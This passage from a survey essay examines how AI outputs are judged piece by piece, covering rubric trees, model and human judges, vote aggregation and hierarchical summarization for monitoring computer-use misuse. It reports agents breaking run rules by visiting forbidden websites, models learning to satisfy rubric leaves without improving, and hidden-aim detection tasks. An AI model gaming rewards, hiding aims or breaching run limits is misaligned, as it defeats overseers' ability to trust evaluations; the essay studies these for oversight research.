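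The labellers' instructions made such errors hard to remove. Labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it, which above the leaves was itself a set of summaries. A labeller following the instructions one level up would therefore mark "marriage" as accurate. The researchers would have preferred to let labellers consult the book when its summaries seemed contradictory, but this was too complicated to build at the time. Labellers also agreed with each other less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so their judgments were least reliable near the top, where the most errors had built up.

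Some important facts never reached the top summary. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that Obama had been president. The researchers also worried about novels in which love or resentment builds up through details too small to include in any chapter's summary. But the tree made mistakes easier to trace, because a reader who doubted a statement could follow it down to the original passage.

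### Judging the whole is unreliable too

These failures have to be compared with those of flat evaluation. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) examined four collections of short AI-written summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to a source. A single unsupported sentence is supposed to make the whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge each sentence, and found that the human verdicts generally followed the average of these judgments more closely than the judgment of the worst sentence. This held for all five models on two of the collections and for three of the five on the others.

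They then looked at summaries that people had called faithful but in which each of the five models had flagged at least one sentence, though not necessarily the same one. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries marked as faithful, depending on the collection. A person checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The summaries averaged only two to eight sentences, so people missed errors even in texts that take a minute to read. This is good evidence for asking people about each sentence separately, although it doesn't show how well they would judge them.

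*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) directly compared having people answer whole questions with having them answer parts of split ones. For the split questions, GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine subquestions and answered those it was confident about. People answered the remaining 20% or so, and the model combined the results. The table gives the number of correct answers on 122 questions that the model had found hard. When people answered whole questions, their answers were combined by majority vote.

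| Type of question | Questions | People, whole question | People and AI, subquestions | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to find on the web | 20 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| Long texts | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Whether an AI assistant is acting suspiciously | 17 | 9 | 0 | 14 |
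| All | 122 | 43 (35.2%) | 36 (29.5%) | 46 (37.7%) |

Splitting did worse overall only because of the 17 questions about suspicious behaviour, in which people had to read a conversation and decide whether the AI assistant had a hidden aim. When the conversation was about gardening, the model wrote subquestions about the gardening advice. None of them were about whether the assistant was deceptive, so answering them all correctly didn't help determine whether it had a hidden aim. Without those 17 questions, splitting and whole questions score almost the same, at 36 and 34 out of 105.

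On long texts, the model passed only 0.5% of the subquestions to people, and the combined score was the same as the AI's own, so the gain there isn't evidence for human judgment either. The strongest evidence for splitting comes from finding facts on the web, where people answered nearly half of the subquestions and the combination beat both people and AI working alone. But that test had 20 questions, so a difference of two could easily be chance.

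### Specialists who check one claim at a time

All of these judges were non-specialists, apart from the experts who wrote Ought's trees. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used judges with PhD-level expertise. Each specialist proposed research questions in a field where they had published, received AI-written reports on them, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They then judged individual sentences and could consult the full report and the scientific literature.

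A quarter of the sentences were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made most of these by planting an error in a real sentence, such as a misattributed citation or a finding stated too broadly. The specialists knew about the tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. On 143 test sentences, 120 of which contained planted errors, they were right 60.8% of the time.

The specialists did worse than someone who rejected every sentence, who would have scored 84%. They judged about 87 of the 143 sentences correctly, so they missed between about 33 and 56 of the 120 errors, depending on how many of the 23 true sentences they recognised. Like the judges of the film reviews, they were too ready to believe what they read.

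The specialists did much better when they could review an AI system's verdict and the reasons for it. Their accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three, with a stronger AI system in each round. In the first round, they corrected about 32 of their own mistakes and gave up a correct answer only 4 times. But they mainly reviewed sentences on which the AI disagreed with them. On another 16 sentences, both the specialists and the AI were wrong, and none of those errors was corrected in that round.

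Other studies give reasons for caution about this kind of help. Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to a whole question. People's accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI had been right but did not improve significantly where it had been wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two further experiments and likewise concludes that it is not easy to help judges who have seen the output of a system that is usually right. The specialists in *DeepFact* had an advantage because they had made up their own minds first.

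The whole project took more than 400 expert-hours for 944 sentences, or about 25 minutes each. Checking even one sentence can mean reading several papers. At 25 minutes each, checking one important claim in each of the policy report's 216 passages would take 90 hours, compared with about 7 hours to read the report once. Cutting a text into shorter pieces gives each judge less of it to read, but checking whether a piece is true can take just as much work.

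### Before relying on leaf judgments

The first thing to test is whether a leaf makes sense by itself. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers inspected 410 claims a model had extracted from longer answers and found 13 (3.2%) that a reader could not understand without the surrounding text. At the same rate, about 7 of the policy report's 216 passages would be unclear. Judges need a pointer to the full text and a way to say that they can't decide from what they have, because a forced guess would hide that a passage was unclear.

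Planting errors is the most direct way to measure how well judges do. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) recommends working out the right answer independently, keeping a verified copy and introducing one known error. A practitioner should also include some sound leaves and report the scores for sound and flawed leaves separately, since *DeepFact* shows that a single accuracy figure can mislead. The test needs more than a handful of planted errors, because judges who catch 18 of 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. Some of the errors should be omissions, made by deleting a necessary piece of evidence, because those seem to be the hardest for people to catch.

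The wording of the question also matters. For passage 4.2.3 of the bus report, asking "Is this passage sound?" encourages a judge to agree that the present grid connections can supply 300 chargers. A better question is what evidence would show this and whether the passage contains it. Someone should also read the full list of leaf questions and confirm that at least one covers what the overseer originally wanted to know.

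At least two people should judge a sample of the same leaves without seeing each other's answers. They may disagree only because the text is unclear. When 15 researchers judged 80 claims from AI-written reports for *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), much of their disagreement with a model judge came from one system's confusing claims, which an editor could rewrite. Other disagreements will remain even when the text is clear. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether a different model is scheming. Experts can disagree about that after reading everything relevant, and a practitioner who forces a yes or no at such a leaf will make the conclusions above it seem more certain than they are.

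Finally, the practitioner should set the threshold for accepting a leaf before looking at the results, then test it on leaves that were not used to choose it. Ought listed the lack of such a plan among the flaws of its own experiment. On its 49 trees, accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.69 depending on the settings, as large a difference as between showing judges no evidence and showing them a full claim tree.

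## Having language models judge the parts

The specialists in *DeepFact* would need about a year of 40-hour weeks to check the policy report's roughly 5,000 sentences at 25 minutes each. Developers therefore give most leaf judgments to language models. Someone writes down the parts to check, a model marks each one, usually pass or fail, and a program adds up the marks. Methods such as DnA-Eval and TOWER did this on a small scale in 2024, and more recent trees are much larger.

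The list of parts can come from a rubric or from the output itself. For a rubric tree, someone decides what a good output must contain, usually before seeing one. A leaf for the bus report might be "Does the cost estimate include grid connections?" In claim-by-claim fact-checking, a model reads the finished output, lists the claims in it and checks each against a source. Its list for the bus report would include the claim that the existing connections can supply 300 chargers.

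### Marking attempts to repeat published research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested whether AI agents could repeat recent machine-learning research. An agent receives one of 20 conference papers and has to write all the code for the paper's experiments without looking at the original code. The researchers then run the agent's code on a fresh machine and grade the results. Grading one attempt by hand took an expert tens of hours.

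Two research engineers drafted a rubric tree for each paper and revised it with one of the paper's authors. The top node covers the whole paper, and the nodes below it cover its main contributions. They kept splitting nodes until an expert who knows the paper could check each leaf in under 15 minutes. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total, with 69 in the smallest and 1,963 in the largest. Every node has a weight for its importance relative to the others under the same parent, and a parent's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a node has two leaves with weights of 3 and 1, and an attempt passes only the first, the node scores 75%.

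The rubrics have three types of leaf, which give credit for writing the right code, getting it to run, and reproducing the results, which is the real goal. The table shows how well a model judge agreed with human graders on each type. It also gives the average scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best agent in the main test, and of the best human attempts on three of the papers.

| Type of leaf | What the judge decides | Agreement with human graders (F1) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best human attempts |
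|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code seem to implement this step correctly? | 0.72 | 35.4% | 72.4% |
| Execution | Did this step run? | 0.82 | 1.8% | 20.4% |
| Result match | Does the result agree with the paper's? | 0.94 | 0.7% | 8.9% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guessed at random scored 0.49 overall. The model judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now an old model. For each leaf, it received the paper, the criterion and some earlier criteria from the tree. It also received the submission files it had ranked as most relevant, because the whole submission often did not fit in its input. Marking one submission cost about $66, while Starace and colleagues estimated that an expert would cost $1,200.

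They tested the judge on five partial replications they had graded by hand, and it was right on about 83% of the leaves. It did best at comparing results and worst at deciding whether code was correct, the task most like reviewing the Bun rewrite.

A judge's errors don't cancel out completely, even over hundreds of leaves. If a judge is right 83% of the time on both good and bad leaves, and all leaves have equal weight, an attempt that satisfies 20% of the leaves will score about 30% on average, because the judge has many more chances to pass a bad leaf than to fail a good one. An attempt that satisfies 80% will score about 70%. The better attempt still scores higher, so such a judge can rank agents, but it is less suitable for deciding whether an attempt has reached a fixed standard.

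The judge scores only the leaves, on the assumption that a node is satisfied whenever everything below it is. The papers' authors were well placed to check that assumption. But good leaf scores could not show that an agent had done the work itself, so Starace and colleagues used a separate program to search the agents' logs for forbidden websites and reviewed the matches by hand. They disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

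### Trees for web research

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), from Ohio State University and Amazon, applies rubric trees to 130 web research tasks, such as finding five pieces of furniture within a budget. Prices and stock change, so there is no fixed answer key. Instead, the leaves check whether the answer meets the user's requirements and whether the pages it cites support it. The average tree has 34 leaves, and the largest has 357.

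Averaging would give some requirements too little weight. If the furniture goes over budget, the node above fails, whatever else the agent got right. Other checks depend on earlier ones. When a task asks for a paper and then for its first author's email address, an agent that finds the wrong paper gets no credit for the address.

A language model drafted the marking program for each task and people corrected it in two rounds. The tasks and programs together took at least 1,000 hours of human work. To test the programs, a person who knew the tasks independently marked 720 leaves and disagreed with the model judge on 35. A developer of the judging programs reviewed these disagreements and found that the person was wrong on 27 and the judge on 7, which gives the judge an accuracy of 99%. On the remaining leaf, the sources contradicted each other.

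This result probably overstates the judge's accuracy a little, because nobody rechecked the 685 leaves on which the person and the judge agreed, and both may have been wrong on some of them. It is still much better than PaperBench's result, probably because a web page often states the answer outright, while a judge of code has to work out whether the code is correct.

### One overall mark or many small ones

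A model that marks leaves accurately might be just as accurate giving the whole output a single mark. Testing this requires having the same model do both.

The largest reported advantage for splitting comes from law. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, used questions to which attorneys had written model answers. Their method, DeCE, splits the AI's answer into claims and finds what share of them the attorney's answer supports, which is the precision *P*. It also splits the essential part of the attorney's answer into criteria and finds what share of them the AI's answer meets, which is the recall *R*. To combine the two, they used a score that gives recall more weight:

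F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

An answer scores 0.73 if four of its six claims are supported and it meets three of four criteria. DeCE's scores correlated with legal experts' scores at 0.78. When the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave each answer a single mark from 0 to 4, the correlation was only 0.35.

The comparison gives DeCE an advantage, because the experts' scores were also F2 scores, calculated from their own part-by-part marks. Splitting alone can't explain the gap, because RAGChecker, which also checks separate claims, reached only 0.38. The criteria that DeCE takes from each attorney's answer probably account for much of the difference.

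*EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) splits responses differently and reports a smaller gain. Its system picks out the passages of a response that are relevant to a criterion, labels what each one does and marks it as good or bad. The response's score is the share of these passages marked good. On pairs of responses where people had preferred one, this score picked the preferred response 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.5% when the same model scored responses from 1 to 5. On the hardest conversations the figures were 55.9% and 52.9%, both close to chance. Some of the gain may come from the finer scale, since the model sometimes gave two poor responses the same score on the five-point scale.

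Splitting also helped people check the judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, gives this as a main reason for the move to rubrics, because a single score doesn't show the reasons behind it. In a study by Kim and colleagues, ten practitioners found an average of 3.4 faults in the model's evaluations when they saw marks for separate passages, and 2.3 when they saw an overall score with a written justification. With separate marks, they found fewer faults in the outputs themselves (2.7 against 3.6), though this difference could be due to chance. Some said they lost sight of the "bigger picture", such as whether a story was coherent.

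Splitting should help most when a mostly correct text contains a small error. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a single check of a whole summary caught only 52% of the faulty ones, because one false claim had little effect on the overall verdict. *Averaging Bias* found the same weakness in human verdicts on short summaries. In *Decomposed Entailment*, checking claim by claim often caught 95% or more of the faulty summaries but raised more false alarms. The claim-by-claim system also divided up the source text, so splitting the claims may not account for all of the improvement.

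Results from essay marking are less favourable. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly models and people ranked essays, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o scored 0.44 for overall quality and between 0.36 and 0.50 for five separate criteria. The open model Llama 3.1 scored 0.58 overall and between 0.49 and 0.56 on the criteria. Giving GPT-4o three sample essays and more context raised its agreement on the criteria to between 0.47 and 0.55, but the same additions did not help Llama.

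Once a rubric exists, judging each criterion separately may not matter much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared one request per criterion with a single request for the whole rubric. On students' chemistry answers, judging all the criteria at once changed the accuracy of three models by −0.9, +0.7 and +2.2 points, all small enough to be chance. For short outputs, a developer can save money by sending the whole rubric in one request. An output too long for the judge to read at once still needs splitting.

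### Splitting the answer or the reference

The most carefully controlled comparison is Zhang (2026), *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*. A model received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete answer counted as partly supported. The model used one of three methods: splitting the candidate into claims and looking for each in the reference, judging the candidate as a whole using a short rubric, or splitting the reference into claims and looking for each in the candidate. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on 400 answers per test.

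| Test | Judge | Split the candidate | Judge as a whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 97.8 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| Ambiguous questions with several answers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 |
| Questions answered by a list | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 92.8 | 99.8 | 99.5 |

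On the ambiguous questions, splitting the candidate was worse than not splitting. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, because it listed only the claims the answer contained, and those were all correct. It recognised 87% when it split the reference instead. In a smaller test, asking the judge to consider completeness while it split the candidate did not close the gap.

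Splitting the bus report's cost estimate gives six figures to check, none of them for new grid connections. An overseer could instead split the accounts of another city that has already switched to electric buses, and look for each of that city's costs in the estimate. If the city paid for grid connections, the judge would notice that the estimate leaves them out.

This advantage depends on what counts as a correct verdict. Zhang made the incomplete answers by cutting the reference list in half, so detecting them was almost the same task as checking the reference item by item. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but not exhaustive. For example, one accepted answer gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution but not the date Congress passed it. Against these labels, splitting the candidate came out ahead by one or two answers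 for each judge, and splitting the reference came last. A developer therefore has to decide whether an omission counts as an error before choosing what to split.

### When splitting makes fact-checking worse

Some fact-checking studies reported gains from splitting claims, and others reported losses. Hu, Long and Wang investigated why in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025). Some of the variation comes from the evidence supplied with each subclaim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one collection when every subclaim had its own matching evidence. F1 barely changed when every subclaim had the same evidence as the original claim. On another collection, adding subclaims with no evidence or verdicts of their own lowered F1 by 0.07.

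Irrelevant subquestions also cause problems. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting claims about numbers made a model less accurate, mainly because some subquestions led its reasoning towards side issues. When checking the claim that chargers will cost £25 million, for example, a model might ask how many other cities use electric buses. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) points out that one fixed way of splitting does not suit claims that contain very different amounts of information.

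A split can also remove context that makes a passage acceptable. Kim and colleagues' system marked several sentences as harmful in a response to the question "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" The sentences sound worse when it isn't clear that they are about a balloon.

Splitting takes more time and money even when it doesn't reduce accuracy. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it multiplied both by two to four and made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Better judges may need fewer splits. Starace and colleagues tried cutting off the PaperBench tree at a set level and having their judge give one score to each branch below it. On one submission, stopping at the third level gave nearly the same total score as grading the full tree, at a tenth of the cost. This worked badly in some other cases, but they expect to grade larger branches as models improve.

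These results support splitting when the judge would otherwise overlook a small fault or when the output is too long to read at once. They give little reason to split a short claim that a good model can already check.

### Missing, duplicated and badly weighted criteria

A model can draw up reasonable criteria from a good answer. Legal experts reviewed all 979 criteria that DeCE had taken from the attorneys' answers. They reworded 12%, removed 0.7% and added 2%. But the attorneys had already decided what a good answer should include. Writing a rubric without such an answer is harder, and Starace and colleagues found that models in early 2025 could not reliably write a PaperBench rubric from start to finish.

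*Prosa* (2026), a test of AI chat in Portuguese, borrows from Recursive Rubric Decomposition, a method that splits criteria into finer ones, filters them and assigns weights. According to *Prosa*, rubrics refined this way made judges more accurate and gave steadier rewards for training on several open-ended tasks. This is a promising way to write rubrics, but it can still miss criteria that nobody thought of.

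Duplicate leaves can distort the total by counting the same thing twice. Very uneven branches have a similar effect. In the largest PaperBench tree, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves check whether some step ran, and only 22 compare results with the paper. If all leaves had equal weight, the results would make up about 1% of the mark. PaperBench sets weights by hand to prevent this. Kim and colleagues give every passage equal weight, and found that their system sometimes failed because a serious fault counted no more than a trivial one.

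Even carefully chosen weights can produce a misleading total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0% overall on PaperBench but passed less than 1% of the result leaves. The overall score is a useful measure of progress towards replicating a paper, but it doesn't mean that the model replicated a fifth of the research. Similarly, a bus report would score 98% if it passed 49 of 50 equally weighted leaves and failed only the one about grid connections, even if it recommended a plan that would lose money.

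Partial credit makes judgments of the leaves less reliable. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) has 2,593 criteria for long AI-written research reports. Model judges agreed with people at an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 when each criterion was a pass or a fail, and about 20 points lower when the judges could also give partial credit. Splitting a half-satisfied criterion into two clear ones is better than letting the judge give partial credit.

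### Training a model on its marks

If developers use the marks as a reward, the model learns to pass the leaves, whether or not the work gets better. Suppose one leaf is the question "Does the bus report compare electric buses with hybrids?" A model can pass by adding a paragraph that mentions hybrids and dismisses them, but the council is no better informed. Because the total is a sum of many small marks, a model can raise it a lot this way.

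Test designers take precautions against this. Agents in PaperBench never see the rubric, although Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes in so many of the rubric's leaves. *Mind2Web 2* keeps the marking programs for 120 of its 130 tasks private, partly so that nobody can use them as a training reward. A developer who wants to train on a rubric can't hide it completely from the model, because the model learns about the criteria from its rewards.

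*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three model judges were much stricter than experts when marking whether an output met each criterion. The models agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' fail marks but only 22% to 49% of their pass marks. By contrast, the human judges in Ought's experiment and in *DeepFact* were too ready to accept what they read. The models were not necessarily wrong, because the experts may have been too lenient. The paper's explanation is that the models and experts treated partly satisfied criteria differently. In training, such a strict judge would give little reward for work that experts would accept, and might teach the model being trained to spell out each criterion in the judge's terms.

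The experts also compared whole outputs, and the models' majority vote agreed with them 69% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. Such comparisons are a useful check on training if they aren't used in the reward. If leaf marks keep rising but experts no longer prefer the newer outputs, the model is probably learning to satisfy the rubric without getting better at the task.

### Summaries of summaries for monitoring

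A rubric is least useful when the overseer doesn't know what to look for. Anthropic had this problem in October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which uses fake clicks to defraud advertisers. The individual requests look the same, so a judge that marks them one at a time can't distinguish the two uses.

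*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's solution. A model first summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The original may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one request, so the model then summarises them together, usually covering everything from one user. This second summary describes the overall pattern, assigns a level of harm and cites typical interactions. A human reviewer can follow the citations to the original text, much as Christiano's agents follow pointers.

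The model's instructions list known harms and also require it to report anything else that looks clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which were not on the list. A fixed set of pass-or-fail leaves would have had no leaf for these attempts.

Anthropic staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough for judging harm and 98% complete enough. Second-level summaries are harder to test because they draw broader conclusions. At launch, reviewers read the summary first. If they agreed that it suggested misuse, they opened the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Reviewers can identify false alarms this way, but to measure how often a harmful user gets an innocent-looking summary, they would also have to open a random sample of the cases that the system had not flagged.

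### What is left for people to decide

Models can now take over a lot of routine marking. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) found that replacing one human marker in a group with a model did not lower the group's agreement on 91 of 103 criteria for students' answers. The paper still calls for human review before anyone uses the system. Agreement also doesn't show that the marks are correct, since markers can agree on a wrong mark.

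Much of the human work moves from grading outputs to writing the criteria. Each PaperBench rubric took many tens of hours. If a rubric takes 60 hours to write and saves 12 hours of expert grading per attempt, it takes five attempts to recover the time spent writing it. This makes rubrics well suited to a benchmark, which involves many attempts at the same task. But a city that commissions one bus report might spend as long writing the rubric as reading the report.

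In these tests, the rubric writers and judges also had a lot to work from. PaperBench starts from a finished paper and DeCE from an attorney's answer, and the judge in *Mind2Web 2* can open the cited pages. An overseer of new research often has none of these and has to decide what a sound result would look like before anyone has produced one. Recursive decomposition is most needed in that situation, and the high agreement figures from these tests are little evidence about it.

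People also have to choose the weights, because a model that sets how much cleaner air counts against cost is making the council's decision.

A person has to check a sample of the model's judgments, with the same precautions as for human judges. The sample should cover every type of leaf, because a model that is good at comparing results may be much worse at reading code. When the person and the model disagree, another person should check the evidence, since in *Mind2Web 2* the human was wrong almost four times as often as the model. A few of the leaves on which they agreed should also be checked against the evidence.

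## Combining judgments of parts into a verdict on the whole

Someone has to choose a rule for combining the marks on the smallest parts to decide whether to accept the whole work. Different rules can give opposite verdicts on the same marks.

The weakest-link rule, which Ought used on its claim trees, accepts the whole only if the judges find every step valid. A weighted sum, as in PaperBench, multiplies each mark by its importance and adds the results. A third rule multiplies together the judges' estimates of the probability that each step is correct. The table applies the three rules to two invented arguments with 20 steps each. All steps have equal weight, so the weighted sum is an average.

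| Rule | Nineteen steps at 99%, one at 40% | Twenty steps at 95% | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (each step needs at least 50%) | Reject | Accept | The conclusion needs every step, and small doubts don't matter |
| Average | 96% | 95% | Strong parts can make up for weak ones, and the weights are right |
| Product | 33% | 36% | The conclusion needs every step, and doubts about different steps are independent |

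Averaging the scores of the parts suits an essay, in which a good section can make up for a dull one, but not a proof, because one invalid step invalidates the whole. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) scores AI-generated pictures by averaging over a list of separate questions, and acknowledges that high scores on other questions can partly offset failure on a critical requirement.

The weakest-link rule and the product both fail when a conclusion has several separate supports. Suppose any one of three surveys could support a claim on its own, and each has an independent 70% chance of being sound. There is a 97% chance that at least one is sound, but the weakest-link rule rejects the claim if any one is unsound.

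Multiplying also requires each score to be the probability that its step is correct. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this probability from a forecast that the solution will end in the right answer. Developers often train step-by-step judges on forecasts, which they estimate by having a model finish a solution several times from each step and counting how often it succeeds. If the forecast is 90% at each of 20 steps, the solution has a 90% chance of ending correctly, but the product is only 12% because multiplying counts the same 10% chance of failure 20 times.

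The choice of rule matters less when a developer only wants to pick the best of several attempts. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compared the product, the lowest score and the average as guides for a model solving mathematics problems, and found that they performed about equally well. *AgentV-RL* (2026) averages the scores from two separate checks to rank solutions, but has a solution revised unless both checks accept it. An overseer deciding whether to merge code or approve a report faces a choice similar to the decision about revision, and should be wary of averages.

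### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose all 20 steps of an argument are valid, and a judge passes each valid step 95% of the time, with independent mistakes. Under the weakest-link rule, the argument passes only if the judge passes all 20 steps, which has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The rule therefore rejects nearly two-thirds of sound arguments of this length.

A majority vote can fix this. If five independent judges look at each step, the panel wrongly rejects a valid step only when at least three of them do:

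10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The panel therefore passes a valid step 99.88% of the time, and the whole argument about 98% of the time.

The overseer also wants to reject bad arguments. The table adds an argument with one invalid step, which each judge passes 30% of the time.

| Method | Sound argument passes | Argument with one invalid step passes |
|---|---|---|
| One judge per step | 36% | 11% |
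| One judge per step, one failed step allowed | 74% | 49% |
| Majority of five independent judges per step | 98% | 16% |

Accepting an argument despite one failed step is a poor solution, because that step may be the invalid one. Having several judges vote on each step works much better, although it lets through slightly more bad arguments than a single judge does. A single judge often rejects a bad argument by mistakenly failing one of its valid steps, and voting prevents most of these mistakes.

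Voting helps only if each judge is more likely than not to judge the step correctly. If each judge passes the invalid step 60% of the time, a panel of five passes it 68% of the time. The bad argument is then accepted 67% of the time, compared with 23% for a single judge. This is a realistic worry, because Ought's judges tended to believe most steps even in arguments for false claims.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that the arithmetic can work on a very long task. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. They asked a model for each move separately, and repeated the question until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability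 *p* and has only one plausible wrong answer, the right move wins with probability

*p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

If each answer has a 99% chance of being correct, requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 36% chance of making a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The system solved the puzzle with no errors, using fairly small models.

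Meyerson and colleagues carried out a task rather than judging one, and its steps were already defined. Their method also needs the right answer to be more likely than any particular wrong one at every step. The Towers of Hanoi meets this condition well, because each move has a definite answer that follows from the positions of the disks. The researchers also threw away answers that showed signs of trouble, such as bad formatting, because these were more likely to share the same mistakes.

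### When judges make the same mistakes

If a confusing sentence misleads all five judges, their five votes are no more reliable than one. In the 20-step example, if the judges share all their mistakes, the sound argument passes 36% of the time, the same as with a single judge. If they share only half, so that all five wrongly reject the same 2.5% of valid steps and their other mistakes are independent, it passes 60% of the time. Five thousand judges would do no better, because voting can't correct a mistake that every judge makes.

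Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for language models. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to deciding whether a quotation supports a claim. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On 1,000 items, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. A simulation of judges with the same individual error rates but independent mistakes predicted that the majority would be right about 94% of the time.

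All nine models were wrong on 51 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

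People disagree about many of the items, so some of the models' mistakes are debatable. Ambiguity is not the main explanation, though, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. By a rough comparison, ten human labels for each item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also share mistakes, but less than these models do.

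In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that a panel of 32 models was still worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes by this measure. They then replaced up to two members of panels of five or seven, removing some of the most accurate models because their errors overlapped and adding less accurate ones. This raised their measure of diversity by 25% to 56%, but accuracy by no more than 1.1 percentage points. The change is worth making because it costs nothing, but it leaves the judges far from independent.

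*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) found that giving better automated judges more weight worked much better than taking a plain average, although the usual ways of setting weights need examples with known answers. Kohli found that weighting barely helped. The results are compatible because weights can reduce the influence of a bad judge but can't correct a mistake that good judges share. An overseer with money for more judges would probably gain more by spending it on a different kind of check, such as running the code or opening the cited source, than on more models reading the same text.

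### How likely a large guide is to be true

Even perfect judgments of single statements may not determine the verdict on the whole. This is a central problem for learning the prior, in which Prior(*Z*) is the probability that everything in the guide *Z* is true. A person can estimate how likely it is that huskies look like wolves, but *Z* may contain billions of statements.

If 1,000 statements are independent and each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Without assuming independence, that chance could be anything from 0 to 99.9%.

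If each of 1,000 statements is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true depends on how their errors are related. The chance is 99.9% if the statements are true or false together, as with 1,000 figures copied from a single table that has a 0.1% chance of being a complete fabrication. It is 0 if someone is known to have altered exactly one of the figures, which is equally likely to be any of them. Each figure is still 99.9% likely to be correct, so a judge who sees one figure at a time gives the same answers in both cases.

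The search for *Z* only has to compare one guide with another, so very small probabilities are fine as long as the comparison is accurate. Suppose a guide states one fact in four ways, and the fact has a 90% chance of being true. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 66%, but the right answer is still about 90%, so repetition wrongly lowers the guide's score. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) discusses how a dishonest debater could exploit this by choosing statements that seem independent but aren't, and arguing that a good guide is very unlikely to be true.

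### Judging a few statements at a time

Geoffrey Irving, who wrote most of that discussion, points out that people already handle large bodies of information by building an argument around a few statements whose connections they can think through. A judge might similarly be able to estimate the probability of all of *Z* from many small groups of statements.

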